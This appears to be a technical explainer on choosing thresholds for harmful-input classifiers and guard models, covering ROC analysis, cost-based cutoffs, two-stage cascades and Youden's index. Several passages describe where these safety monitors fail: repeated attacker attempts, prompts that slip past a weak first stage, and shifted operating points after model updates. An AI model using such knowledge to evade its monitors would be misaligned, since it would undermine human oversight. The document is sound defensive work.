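# Setting decision thresholds for harmful-input classifiers, and how benign formatting shifts their scores

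## What a threshold does in a harmful-input classifier

A harmful-input classifier looks for requests to a language model that seek help with something harmful, such as building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. It gives each request a numerical score, where higher means more likely harmful, and flags the request if the score is at or above a fixed number called the threshold or cutoff. The system around the classifier then acts on the flag, for instance by refusing to answer. Training determines the scores, but the operator usually chooses the threshold afterwards and can change it without retraining the classifier. The threshold determines how many harmful requests get through and how many harmless ones the system stops.

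The score usually comes from a probe or a guard model. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that reads the internal activations of the language model it monitors. A guard model is a separate language model trained or prompted to classify inputs as safe or unsafe.

### From request to score

Suppose a user asks how to reset the password on a router. The language model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer of its network turns each token into a long list of numbers, the activations. A linear probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and then adds a learned offset. The result, called a logit, can be any number, positive or negative. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns it into a probability between 0 and 1. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an account of probes and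 other classifiers built at Anthropic, write the whole calculation as

p = σ(Wᵀψ + b),

where ψ stands for the activations, W for the weights and b for the offset. A request has many tokens, so the probe must also combine many values into one, most simply by averaging.

If the router question has a logit of −4, its probability is 0.02, and a threshold of 0.5 lets it pass. A request for working ransomware with a logit of +2 has a probability of 0.88, so the classifier flags it. The sigmoid always increases with the logit, so it preserves the order of inputs. A cutoff of 0.5 on the probability is therefore the same rule as a cutoff of 0 on the logit, and 0.9 corresponds to about 2.2. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sequence at Google DeepMind: weighted sum, offset, sigmoid, comparison with a threshold, and then either normal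 generation or a protective measure.

Probes need little extra computation because the language model computes the activations anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a guard model with four billion parameters.

A guard model computes its score from the text itself. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a guard model whose prompt has four parts: the kind of message to judge, a list of unsafe categories, the conversation, and the required form of the answer. The first token of the answer is "safe" or "unsafe". A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary before it emits one, and the probability of "unsafe" serves as the score. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes a guard model that answers "Yes"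 or "No" when asked whether there is a risk. Its developers add up the probabilities of all likely tokens that contain "yes", regardless of capitals or spacing, and do the same for "no". If the sums are 0.27 for "yes" and 0.63 for "no", the unsafe share is 0.27/0.90, or 0.30.

A guard model normally prints only its label, and an operator who wants a score has to extract the token probabilities, as *TWGuard* (2026) explains for a guard model adapted to Taiwan. Using the printed label amounts to setting a threshold of 0.5, since the model prints whichever of the two words is more probable. The input with an unsafe share of 0.30 would pass as safe at that threshold, but it would be flagged at a cutoff of 0.25. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which compares recent guard models including Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, still treats 0.5 as the standard cutoff, though that number isn't tied to any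 particular error rate. Some commercial services offer even less choice. Those in *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guard models in Southeast Asian languages, allow only a handful of cutoffs because they return only "low", "medium" or "high", or a whole number from 0 to 7.

### Error rates, the ROC curve and the base rate

A threshold produces two kinds of error: it can flag a benign input or miss a harmful one. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that the classifier flags. Recall, also known as the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of harmful inputs that it flags; the rest are misses. For a cutoff c,

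FPR(c) = P(score ≥ c | benign),
recall(c) = P(score ≥ c | harmful).

These definitions come from the study of diagnostic tests. *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests* states them with "diseased" in place of "harmful". Raising the cutoff can only lower both numbers or leave them unchanged, so an operator cannot reduce false flags without risking more misses unless the scores themselves improve.

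The operating point is the pair of FPR and recall at a given cutoff. Moving the cutoff from the top of the scale to the bottom traces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with FPR on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. The area under the curve, abbreviated AUC or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores above a randomly chosen benign one, with a tie counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explains this interpretation for positive and negative cases in medical imaging.

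The base rate is the share of real traffic that is harmful. It doesn't affect FPR, which is measured only on benign inputs, or recall, which is measured only on harmful ones. It does affect the number of false flags per day. When harmful requests are very rare, most flagged requests can come from innocent users even if the FPR is low.

### A score model with two normal curves

A simple model makes these quantities easy to calculate. Let benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores a normal distribution with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. The scores here are on an open-ended scale, like logits, in units of the benign spread. This is the standard textbook model of an ROC curve, as *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images* notes, and the distance between the two means is its only parameter.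 With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

FPR(c) = 1 − Φ(c),
recall(c) = 1 − Φ(c − 3).

| Cutoff | FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 91% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 75% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 46% |

With the cutoff at 1.5, halfway between the means, the classifier flags 6.7% of benign inputs and misses 6.7% of harmful ones. A service with a million benign requests a day would get about 67,000 false flags daily. Raising the cutoff to 3.09 reduces these to 1,000, but the classifier then misses more than half of the harmful inputs, because the cutoff is slightly above the average harmful score. Real scores may not follow a normal curve, especially in the tails, where strict cutoffs lie. The model illustrates how moving the cutoff changes both error rates, but it doesn't predict those rates for any particular detector.

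### How a high AUC can go with a poor operating point

The model's AUC is Φ(3/√2), or 0.983, which would count as excellent in most evaluations. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it is the same for every row of the table, including the row where recall is 46%.

Part of the explanation is that the region of the ROC plot where FPR is below 1% has a width of 0.01, so it can contribute at most 0.01 to the area. A detector could catch no harmful inputs at those FPRs and still have an AUC of 0.99. An operator who can tolerate only one false flag per thousand harmless inputs has to work entirely within that region. For this reason, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, replaced the ordinary AUC with a version that spaces the FPR axis logarithmically between 0.1% and 10%, and *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) recommends judging safety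 detectors at the operating points they will use in deployment.

A monitor with a high AUC can still miss many positive cases once a threshold is set. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a monitor for high-stakes inputs that combined activations with text features. Its AUC was 0.957, but with a threshold set to allow an FPR of at most 5%, it detected only 64% of positive cases. Some of the misses were due to a cautious threshold, since Gao had only 69 benign calibration examples and chose a cutoff that would respect the limit with 95% confidence. The FPR on the test data was 0.7%. A second monitor, which predicted whether an AI agent would follow instructions planted in a tool's output, had an AUC of 0.92 but detected none of 38 positive cases at the 5% setting. These two figures are not directly comparable, because the AUC describes single attempts and the detection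 count describes groups of up to ten. The 38 cases were also fewer than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance.

The same improvement can also change AUC and recall at a fixed false positive rate (FPR) by very different amounts. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam-detecting probes on one to ten real positive examples, then doubled the number of positives by adding synthetic ones. For the five best kinds of probe, AUC rose by 0.026 on average, while recall at 1% FPR rose by 0.104.

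Another weakness of AUC is that it stays the same when every score rises by the same amount, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If the cutoff stays fixed, such a shift changes the operating point. In the two-normal model with a cutoff of 3.09, adding 1 to every score raises FPR from 0.1% to 1.8% and recall from 46% to 82%, while AUC remains 0.983.

Shire and Kim (2026) observed nearly this in practice in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, froze both the probe and the threshold, and replaced the underlying language model with an updated version. Across 18 combinations of update and dataset, the FPR at least doubled in ten and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC changed by at most 0.0058 in each combination, so a team that monitored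 only AUC would have missed these shifts.

### What follows a flag

How much a false flag matters depends on what the system does with a flagged request. It may refuse it or escalate it to a second check, such as a slower and more accurate classifier or a human reviewer. It may also just log the request for later study, in which case the user notices nothing.

One classifier can trigger several of these actions. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guardrail for Bangla-language models, refuses a request when its unsafe score reaches 0.43, sends it to review when the classifier is too uncertain about the class, and allows the rest. Kramár and colleagues tested two cutoffs on one probe. Requests that score below the lower cutoff pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and only those in between go to a large language model for a verdict.

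The threshold for escalating an exchange can be far looser than the threshold for refusing it. In the production system of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, a linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines the probe's logit with that of a guard model. During a month-long shadow deployment on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the complete system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Refusing 5.5% of all traffic would make the probe unusable, but escalating that share is acceptable for a first filter.

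### Few harmful examples, many benign ones

Measuring recall at a cutoff requires harmful inputs with reliable labels, which are hard to obtain. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assume that harmful inputs make up a negligible fraction of production traffic. If the base rate were one in ten thousand, a reviewer would have to read about a million random requests to find a hundred harmful ones. Labelling also takes judgement and, in fields such as biology or computer security, expertise.

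Even a well-funded project can have few examples of some kinds of harm. An expert team at Meta labelled 13,997 prompts and responses for Inan and colleagues, but only 89 of the prompts concerned suicide and self-harm, and 166 concerned guns and illegal weapons. The project set aside a quarter of the data for evaluation, which would leave about 22 self-harm prompts to test on. Developers often fill the gap with synthetic examples. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, for instance, trained on about 70,000 prompts, all written by language models and half of them harmful. Synthetic requests are useful for training, but recall measured on them applies to real misuse only to the extent that they resemble it.

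Benign inputs are easier to collect. Where harm is rare, a random, unlabelled sample of traffic is almost entirely benign, and operators without their own traffic can use public collections of chatbot conversations instead. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the cutoffs of several classifiers so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, one such collection. An operator can therefore have many thousands of inputs for estimating FPR but only a few dozen for estimating recall.

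This imbalance shapes two questions for an operator: where to set the cutoff with few labelled harmful examples as a guide, and whether the cutoff will keep its error rates when the same request arrives inside a template, a code file or a long document. With its cutoff fixed, the plain averaging probe that Kramár and colleagues used as a baseline missed 14% of short attack prompts and 99% of attack prompts embedded in long stretches of code. The two test sets contained different requests, so the surrounding code may not account for the whole gap.

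## Choosing which errors to limit

An operator has to decide what the cutoff should achieve before choosing a rule for placing it. A rule that allows one false flag per thousand benign requests and a rule that minimises the total harm from both kinds of error usually give different cutoffs for the same scores. Which rule is right depends on how bad each kind of error is, the base rate, and what the system does after a flag, so more labelled data won't settle the choice.

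### The cutoff with the lowest expected cost

Suppose the operator can put a cost on each error: C_F for flagging a benign request and C_M for missing a harmful one. With π for the base rate, the expected cost per request at a cutoff c is

cost(c) = (1 − π) × C_F × FPR(c) + π × C_M × (1 − recall(c)).

Raising the cutoff slightly lets through the requests whose scores were just above it. The operator saves C_F for every benign request among them and loses C_M for every harmful one. At the best cutoff, the savings and losses are equal. If f₀(c) and f₁(c) are the densities of benign and harmful scores at c, this condition is

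f₁(c) / f₀(c) = (1 − π) × C_F / (π × C_M).

In the two-normal model, both groups have the same variance s². The ratio on the left is then exp[(d/s²) × (c − m)], where d is the distance between the means and m is their midpoint. Taking logarithms and solving for c gives

c* = m + (s²/d) × ln[(1 − π) × C_F / (π × C_M)].

If half of all requests were harmful and both errors were equally serious, the logarithm would be zero and the best cutoff would be the midpoint. The best cutoff is higher when harmful requests are rarer or false flags are more serious, and lower when misses are more serious. The shift is larger when the two groups' scores are close together, because a detector that separates them poorly needs a more extreme score to justify a flag.

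In the example from the previous section, d is 3, s² is 1 and m is 1.5. A million requests at a base rate of 0.1% contain 1,000 harmful requests and 999,000 benign ones. If the two errors are equally bad, the logarithm is ln 999, or 6.9, and the best cutoff is 1.5 + 6.9/3, or 3.8.

| Cost of a miss, in false flags | Best cutoff | Harmful requests caught | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
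| 1 | 3.80 | 211 | 72 | 75% |
| 10 | 3.03 | 486 | 1,200 | 29% |
| 100 | 2.27 | 768 | 11,700 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 1.50 | 933 | 66,700 | 1.4% |

If misses and false flags are weighted equally, the classifier is hardly worth running. Flagging nothing gives a total loss of 1,000, one unit for each miss, and the best cutoff only reduces this to about 860. If a miss is weighted a thousand times as heavily as a false flag, the weighting almost exactly offsets the rarity of harmful inputs, and the best cutoff is back at the midpoint.

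Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful. Unlike FPR and recall, it depends on the base rate:

precision = π × recall / [π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR].

At a cutoff of 3.09, where the FPR is 0.1%, the classifier catches about 464 harmful requests and falsely flags about 1,000 benign ones, so its precision is 32%. If only one request in ten thousand were harmful, precision at the same cutoff would fall to 4%. At a base rate of 0.1%, a classifier reaches 50% precision only if its FPR is about a thousandth of its recall. A cutoff with low precision can still be the best choice. If a miss is as bad as a thousand false flags, the best cutoff in this model has a precision of 1.4%.

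The formula multiplies the base rate by the weight given to a miss, so overestimating either by a factor of ten lowers the cutoff by 0.77 here. Near the middle of the table, that raises false flags from 1,200 to 11,700. The formula also assumes that harmful and benign scores are equally spread out. If harmful scores vary more, it needs extra terms, but the best cutoff is still the one that balances benefits against losses.

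If the score is an accurate probability of harm, the same reasoning gives a simpler rule, which is to flag an input when its score is at least C_F / (C_F + C_M). This threshold is 0.5 if a miss and a false flag are equally bad, and about 0.001 if a miss is a thousand times as bad. But the probability has to be accurate for real traffic. A classifier trained on data that is half harmful, like that of Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, learns probabilities for a base rate of 50%. If the real base rate is 0.1%, an operator who keeps the classifier's cutoff of 0.5 is treating a miss as 999 times as bad as a false flag, perhaps unintentionally.

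### Weighted errors in the Gemini probes

Google DeepMind used an explicit weighting to set the cutoffs of its Gemini probes, which detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates on validation data:

weighted error = Σ(wᵢ × errorᵢ) / Σwᵢ.

Kramár and colleagues give a weight of 50 to the FPR on ordinary benign traffic, 5 to the miss rate on attacks and 2 to the FPR on benign security questions, which resemble attacks. One such question might ask how hackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach. The researchers want to flag ordinary prompts almost never, but they accept an occasional flag on a security question. They also justify the weights by saying that "true negatives are very rare", where "true negatives" evidently means attacks.

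The weight of 2 probably didn't affect the thresholds. According to the paper's overview of its data, the validation set contained only ordinary benign prompts and short attack prompts, so the threshold depended on 50 × FPR + 5 × miss rate. An appendix lists other kinds of validation examples, so the exact mixture is uncertain, but it doesn't list benign security questions either. Those questions do count in the weighted test error, which Kramár and colleagues use to compare detectors.

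A weight ten times higher on false positives might suggest that a false flag is ten times as bad as a miss. It means something quite different, because the weights apply to rates and not to numbers of requests. Comparing the weighted error with the cost formula above gives

C_M / C_F = (1 − π) / (10 × π).

At a base rate of 0.1%, one miss therefore counts as much as about 100 false flags, and at 0.01%, as much as about 1,000. In the two-normal model, a 10-to-1 weighting of rates gives a cutoff of 2.27 whatever the base rate.

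Kramár and colleagues had originally given misses a weight of 1. They changed it to 5 because the lower weight produced very high miss rates, and they published both sets of results. For the probe that they selected for further experiments, the test error rates were:

| Error rate | Weight 5 on misses | Weight 1 on misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benign prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Short benign security questions flagged | 6.7% | 2.0% |
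| Short attack prompts missed | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.3% | 39.4% |
| Attacks rewritten as narratives missed | 42.5% | 69.6% |

The lower weight cut false flags by about 70% and nearly doubled misses on short attacks. The cutoff may not explain the whole difference, since the same weighted error also determines which of a probe's 100 training runs is kept.

The weights also affect which detector appears best. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model prompted to act as a classifier, gives a classification without an adjustable threshold, so its miss and false-positive rates are the same under either weighting. With a weight of 5 on misses, its weighted test error was 2.04%, compared with 2.64% for the selected probe. With a weight of 1, the probe had the lower error, at 0.88% compared with 1.32%.

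### How the action changes the target

How much harm a false flag does depends on the action that follows it. Refusing a harmless question may send a user away, while escalating it only uses some computation and perhaps adds a short delay. A first stage that escalates flagged inputs can therefore have more false flags, as Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* points out.

The two stages can have different kinds of target. In an earlier version of their system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the first classifier's threshold for recall, so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks collected in internal testing. They set the second classifier's threshold to limit flags, so that it flagged no more than 0.1% of WildChat when used alone. About 10% of traffic reached the second classifier, and the full system refused 0.036% of production traffic.

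Sending a flagged request to a weaker model is less severe than refusing it. Anthropic adopted this approach for cybersecurity and biology when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, sending requests that its classifiers flag to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on requests that are probably benign. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger than in any earlier launch. According to Anthropic, the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This is far more than the 0.05% of exchanges refused by the system of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, though a session can contain many exchanges and the newer safeguards cover more topics.

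These flags can do little harm on average while most of the harm affects a few users. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes a test by the evaluation company Vals AI in which Fable 5 scored 75.14% overall when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions. Counting every flag as a failure lowered the overall score only to 74.92%, but it lowered scores far more on benchmarks in flagged fields such as graduate-level science. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that shortly after launch, Fable 5 passed even the elementary question "What is protein?" to another model, though it later answered the question normally.

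Anthropic also had to consider delay, which error rates don't measure. A very broad biology classifier let it release Fable 5 while work on a narrower one continued. Anthropic estimates that waiting for the narrower one would have delayed the model by weeks or months, during which users would have had no access at all, rather than access with many false flags. This argument for a strict setting weakens once a better classifier is ready.

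A single product can also respond more severely to some types of harm than to others. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes classifiers on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 that switch to a weaker model for higher-risk cybersecurity requests but completely block attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. Anthropic charges for some requests that it stops before any output, but only in the categories where its false positive rates are lowest. Flags that cost users money need to be correct more often than flags that only switch the model.

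### Passing, deferring and flagging

Once a cheap classifier screens traffic for an expensive one, its threshold also controls the computing bill. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues write the cost of a two-stage system as

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2,

where f is the fraction of harmless requests that reach the second stage. With a probe that costs 0.1% as much as the main model and a second classifier that costs as much as the main model itself, escalating 5% of harmless requests gives a total of 5.1%. Nearly all of the cost comes from the escalation rate.

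A low escalation rate lowers recall, because the second classifier can't catch a harmful request that the first doesn't escalate. In the two-normal model, a first stage that escalates 5% of benign requests catches 91% of harmful ones, so the whole system can catch at most 91%. Raising that limit to 99% would require a cutoff of 0.67, which would escalate a quarter of benign requests. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that an attacker who gets a prompt past the weaker classifier never faces the stronger one. On fixed test data, they sometimes found that two stages performed slightly better than the strong classifier alone, probably because the two classifiers made different errors. They caution that this gain may not hold against people who look for weaknesses in the first stage.

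Screening also changes the base rate for the second stage. With the 5% setting and a million requests, about 50,000 benign and 910 harmful requests reach the second classifier, so the base rate there is 1.8% instead of 0.1%. If the second classifier's scores followed the same two-normal model and were independent of the probe's, the best cutoff would be about 2.8 instead of 3.8 if both kinds of error were equally bad. Real classifiers tend to share some mistakes, so the adjustment would differ in practice. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026), a study of a layered filter against malicious instructions in AI agents' tool calls, describes an extreme case in which nearly all inputs that reach a stage belong to one class. A classifier with a threshold chosen for the whole population can then do worse than always giving the same answer.

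A cascade with two thresholds, like the one Kramár and colleagues tested, also lets the first classifier flag the clearest harmful cases itself and pass on only the uncertain ones. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had suggested sorting inputs into harmless, harmful and unsure in this way as a possible improvement.

Costs determine both thresholds. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful given its score, and suppose that the second check costs r and is always right. The expected cost is p × C_M for passing the request, (1 − p) × C_F for flagging it, and r for deferring it. Deferring has the lowest expected cost when p lies between r/C_M and 1 − r/C_F.

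Suppose a miss is as bad as 100 false flags and a second check is as bad as a tenth of one. In the two-normal model at a base rate of 0.1%, the thresholds are 1.5 and 4.53. Of a million requests, about 67,600 score between them and go to the second check, including 871 harmful ones. The first classifier flags 62 harmful requests and about three benign ones outright, and 67 harmful requests pass. Together, the misses, false flags and checks are as bad as about 13,400 false flags, compared with 34,900 for the best single cutoff. The reduction would be smaller if the second check made mistakes.

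With real data, the operator doesn't have to assume a score distribution. Kramár and colleagues start with the most expensive policy, which defers every validation prompt to a large language model, and sort the prompts by probe score. They then calculate how much the weighted error changes as the probe passes more prompts itself, starting from the lowest score, and as it flags more itself, starting from the highest. The error can fall, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong. The choices at the two ends don't affect each other, so the method can always take the next group of prompts from whichever end adds the least error per language-model call saved. This produces a curve of the lowest error for each level of cost, and each corner of the curve corresponds to a pair of thresholds.

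Points between the corners require choosing at random between two pairs of thresholds. The point with the lowest error uses one fixed pair. Kramár and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an attacker could resubmit a request until a random choice went in their favor. A simpler method defers every input that scores within a fixed distance of a single threshold, but it doesn't account for the fact that errors on one side can be more serious than errors on the other.

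One cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower test error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the inference cost. The saving is convincing, but the gain in accuracy is less certain because most of the settings had overlapping confidence intervals and the plotted results come from varying the thresholds and measuring error on the test data. The paper also gives two different figures for the share of requests deferred at the lowest-error setting, 8% in the main text and about 3% in an appendix.

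### A fixed limit on false flags or explicit costs

Many operators set a maximum FPR rather than estimate how much harm each type of error does. This is practical because they can measure FPR on plentiful benign traffic, without knowing the base rate or the damage done by a miss. They can also convert the limit directly into workload, such as the number of false flags reviewers have to handle each day.

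Recall at a given FPR limit still depends on the detector, however. In the two-normal model, an FPR of 0.1% gives a recall of 46% when the means are 3 apart, but only 14% when they are 2 apart. The number of false flags is the same in both cases, so an operator who watches only that number won't notice the weaker detector. An overall FPR also doesn't show which benign prompts are flagged. The Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary benign prompts and 6.7% of short benign security questions, and a single limit on all traffic would mostly reflect the larger group.

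Assigning an explicit weight to each type of error makes such judgements visible. These weights can differ by user and kind of attack, and they imply a lower cutoff when harmful requests become more common. But the inputs are often guesses. Kramár and colleagues changed the weight on misses after seeing the miss rates it produced. This is sensible, but it means they chose the weight partly to reach acceptable error rates, not as an independent estimate of harm.

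For catastrophic harm, weighing misses against false flags can also give an impractical cutoff. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false flag, the formula puts the cutoff at −0.8 in the running example, which would flag 79% of benign requests. An operator would sooner withdraw the service or build a better detector. The calculation also treats each miss as a separate loss, although an attacker can try repeatedly. Even with a recall of 93%, ten independent attempts would give about an even chance that at least one gets through.

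A limit on false flags is therefore the more practical starting point when the base rate and the harm from a miss are both uncertain, provided the operator also works out how much worse a miss must be than a false flag for that limit to be the best choice. In the two-normal model, an FPR of 0.1% is the best choice if a miss is about 8.5 times as bad as a false flag at a base rate of 0.1%, or about 85 times as bad at a base rate of 0.01%. If the operator believes a miss is much worse than that, they should allow more false flags, make the action after a flag less severe, or improve the detector. To work out this ratio for a real detector, the operator must use the few labelled harmful examples available to estimate how the scores of harmful inputs are distributed near the cutoff.

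## Youden's index and midpoint rules compared

Youden's index and the midpoint rules both set a cutoff using simple arithmetic on labelled scores, so an operator can use them without knowing the base rate or how serious a miss would be. They give the same cutoff when the benign and harmful score distributions have the same symmetrical shape, but can differ widely when the shapes differ. Each cutoff still implies a judgement about how serious misses are relative to false alarms.

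### Finding the Youden cutoff

Youden's index, written J, is recall minus FPR at a given cutoff:

J(c) = recall(c) − FPR(c).

Youden's index, J, is 1 if a threshold separates harmful and benign inputs perfectly and 0 if the classifier flags both at the same rate. The Youden cutoff is the threshold with the largest J.

Youden (1950) proposed the index in *Index for rating diagnostic tests* as an objective way to rate medical tests and to decide whether two of them really differ in how well they separate healthy from diseased people. The philosopher C. S. Peirce had published the same formula in 1884, in an article on measuring the success of predictions. Medical researchers now also use the index to set cutoffs, and *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* describes it as one of the oldest and most widely used methods for doing so.

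The search for the best cutoff has four steps:

1. Sort all labelled scores from highest to lowest and start with a cutoff above all of them, where J is 0.
2. Lower the cutoff to each distinct score in turn. Each harmful example that becomes flagged raises J by 1/n₁, where n₁ is the number of harmful examples. Each benign one lowers it by 1/n₀, where n₀ is the number of benign examples.
3. Keep the cutoff with the largest J.
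4. If several cutoffs tie, choose among them by a rule fixed in advance.

J changes only when the cutoff passes an observed score, so there is no need to try other values. Take these twenty scores, ten from benign inputs and ten from harmful ones:

Benign: 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.14, 0.22, 0.41, 0.58
Harmful: 0.35, 0.62, 0.71, 0.78, 0.83, 0.88, 0.91, 0.94, 0.96, 0.98

The nine highest scores all belong to harmful inputs, so J rises by 0.1 as the threshold drops to each one, reaching 0.9 at 0.62.

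| Cutoff | Harmful flagged | Benign flagged | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.8 |
| 0.62 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.9 |
| 0.58 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.8 |
| 0.41 | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.7 |
| 0.35 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.8 |
| 0.22 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.7 |

Below 0.22 only benign scores remain, so J keeps falling as the cutoff drops. J reaches its maximum of 0.9 at every cutoff above 0.58 and up to 0.62.

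A threshold must flag either all inputs with the same score or none of them, which matters for guard models that return only a few distinct values. The formula in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Youden Index* counts a healthy person at or below the cutoff as correctly negative and a diseased person at or above it as correctly positive. This is harmless for continuous scores, but with whole-number scores, a benign and a harmful input that both score at the cutoff would both count as correct, which no threshold can achieve.

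### Choosing a cutoff within the gap

For the twenty scores, a program that returns only observed values and flags anything at or above the cutoff reports 0.62, while one that returns the midpoint of the gap between adjacent scores reports 0.60. Thiele and Hirschfeld (2020) compared several such programs in *cutpointr*, which describes their package for the statistics language R. They found that pROC returns gap midpoints, ROCR and ThresholdROC don't, and cutpointr lets the user choose. They add that these seemingly minute choices become relevant with small datasets.

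The two cutoffs classify all twenty examples identically but treat some new inputs differently. A request that scores 0.61 is flagged at a cutoff of 0.60 but passes at 0.62, so the lower cutoff is wrong if the request is benign and the higher one is wrong if it is harmful. The labelled examples don't show which cutoff is more accurate, because none of them scores between the two. But 0.62 leaves no margin below the lowest-scoring harmful example in the flagged group. If that example's stored score is 0.6196 and the operator enters the printed, rounded value of 0.62, the system misses it.

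Programs also differ on whether a score equal to the cutoff is flagged. In Thiele and Hirschfeld's comparison, cutpointr and ThresholdROC flag scores at or above the cutoff, whereas pROC and ROCR flag only scores above it. A program of the second kind could report 0.58 for the twenty scores, because that cutoff also gives a J of 0.9. If an operator then used 0.58 in a system that flags scores at or above the cutoff, the system would flag the benign example at 0.58, and J would fall to 0.8.

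The choice matters more when the gap is wide. Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tried to tell whether two online services run language models from the same family by comparing how many tokens each reports for the same texts. Among twelve development pairs, the highest different-family similarity was 0.5333 and the lowest same-family similarity was 0.7889, so any cutoff between those values separated them perfectly. Chen set the cutoff at 0.725 by averaging the two tied candidates, the gap midpoint (0.6611) and the lowest same-family score (0.7889). On new pairs, this cutoff missed two of four same-family pairs, which scored 0.5444 and 0.4333. A cutoff of 0.54 would have done equally well on the development pairs and caught the first. No cutoff in the gap would have caught the second, and Chen attributes the failure mainly to the score, which measures whether two services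 process text alike rather than whether their models are related.

Averaging tied cutoffs can also produce a worse cutoff when they lie in different gaps. Suppose the benign score of 0.41 in the example were 0.30. Cutoffs of 0.62 and 0.35 would then both have a J of 0.9, because the higher one misses a harmful input and the lower one flags a benign input. Their average, 0.485, produces both errors and has a J of 0.8. A safer rule is to choose the gap according to which error is worse, then place the cutoff in the middle of that gap.

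### The midpoint rules and the default cutoff

The midpoint of means is halfway between the average benign score and the average harmful score. In the example, the averages are 0.169 and 0.796, so the cutoff is 0.4825. The midpoint of medians uses each group's middle score instead of its average. The medians are 0.09 and 0.855, so the cutoff is 0.4725.

The midpoint rule places the threshold halfway across a gap between neighboring scores, but another rule, such as choosing the largest J, is needed to select the gap. If every harmful example scores above every benign one, the threshold is halfway between the highest benign score and the lowest harmful score.

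The software default is a probability of 0.5, or a logit of 0. It needs no calibration set.

| Rule | Cutoff | Recall | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of medians | 0.4725 | 90% | 10% | 0.8 |
| Midpoint of means | 0.4825 | 90% | 10% | 0.8 |
| Default | 0.50 | 90% | 10% | 0.8 |
| Youden cutoff, gap midpoint | 0.60 | 90% | 0% | 0.9 |
| Youden cutoff, observed score | 0.62 | 90% | 0% | 0.9 |

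The rules' results differ only on the benign input that scores 0.58. Youden's rule had to do at least as well here because it picks the threshold with the largest J on these same scores. A lead of one example is weak evidence of how the rules would compare on new inputs, and sampling error affects each rule differently.

### Why the two rules agree for matching normal curves

For continuous scores, let F₀(c) and F₁(c) be the shares of benign and harmful inputs that score below c. Then

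J(c) = [1 − F₁(c)] − [1 − F₀(c)] = F₀(c) − F₁(c).

The derivative of each share is the density of scores at that point, so

J′(c) = f₀(c) − f₁(c).

The derivative of J is zero at its maximum, so f₀(c) = f₁(c) and the Youden cutoff lies where the two density curves cross. The crossing is a maximum only if benign scores are denser just below it and harmful scores are denser just above it. This is because each small reduction in the cutoff raises recall in proportion to f₁ and FPR in proportion to f₀, which increases J as long as f₁ is larger.

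For two normal distributions with the same variance, the ratio f₁/f₀ is exp[(d/s²) × (c − m)], as in the derivation of the cost formula. The ratio is less than 1 below m, the midpoint of the means, and greater than 1 above it, so J has a single maximum at m. In the two-normal model, this cutoff is 1.5 and J is 0.933 − 0.067 = 0.866.

The proof holds for any two distributions with the same symmetrical, single-peaked shape, not only normal ones. Their densities are equal halfway between their centres because that point is equally far from both.

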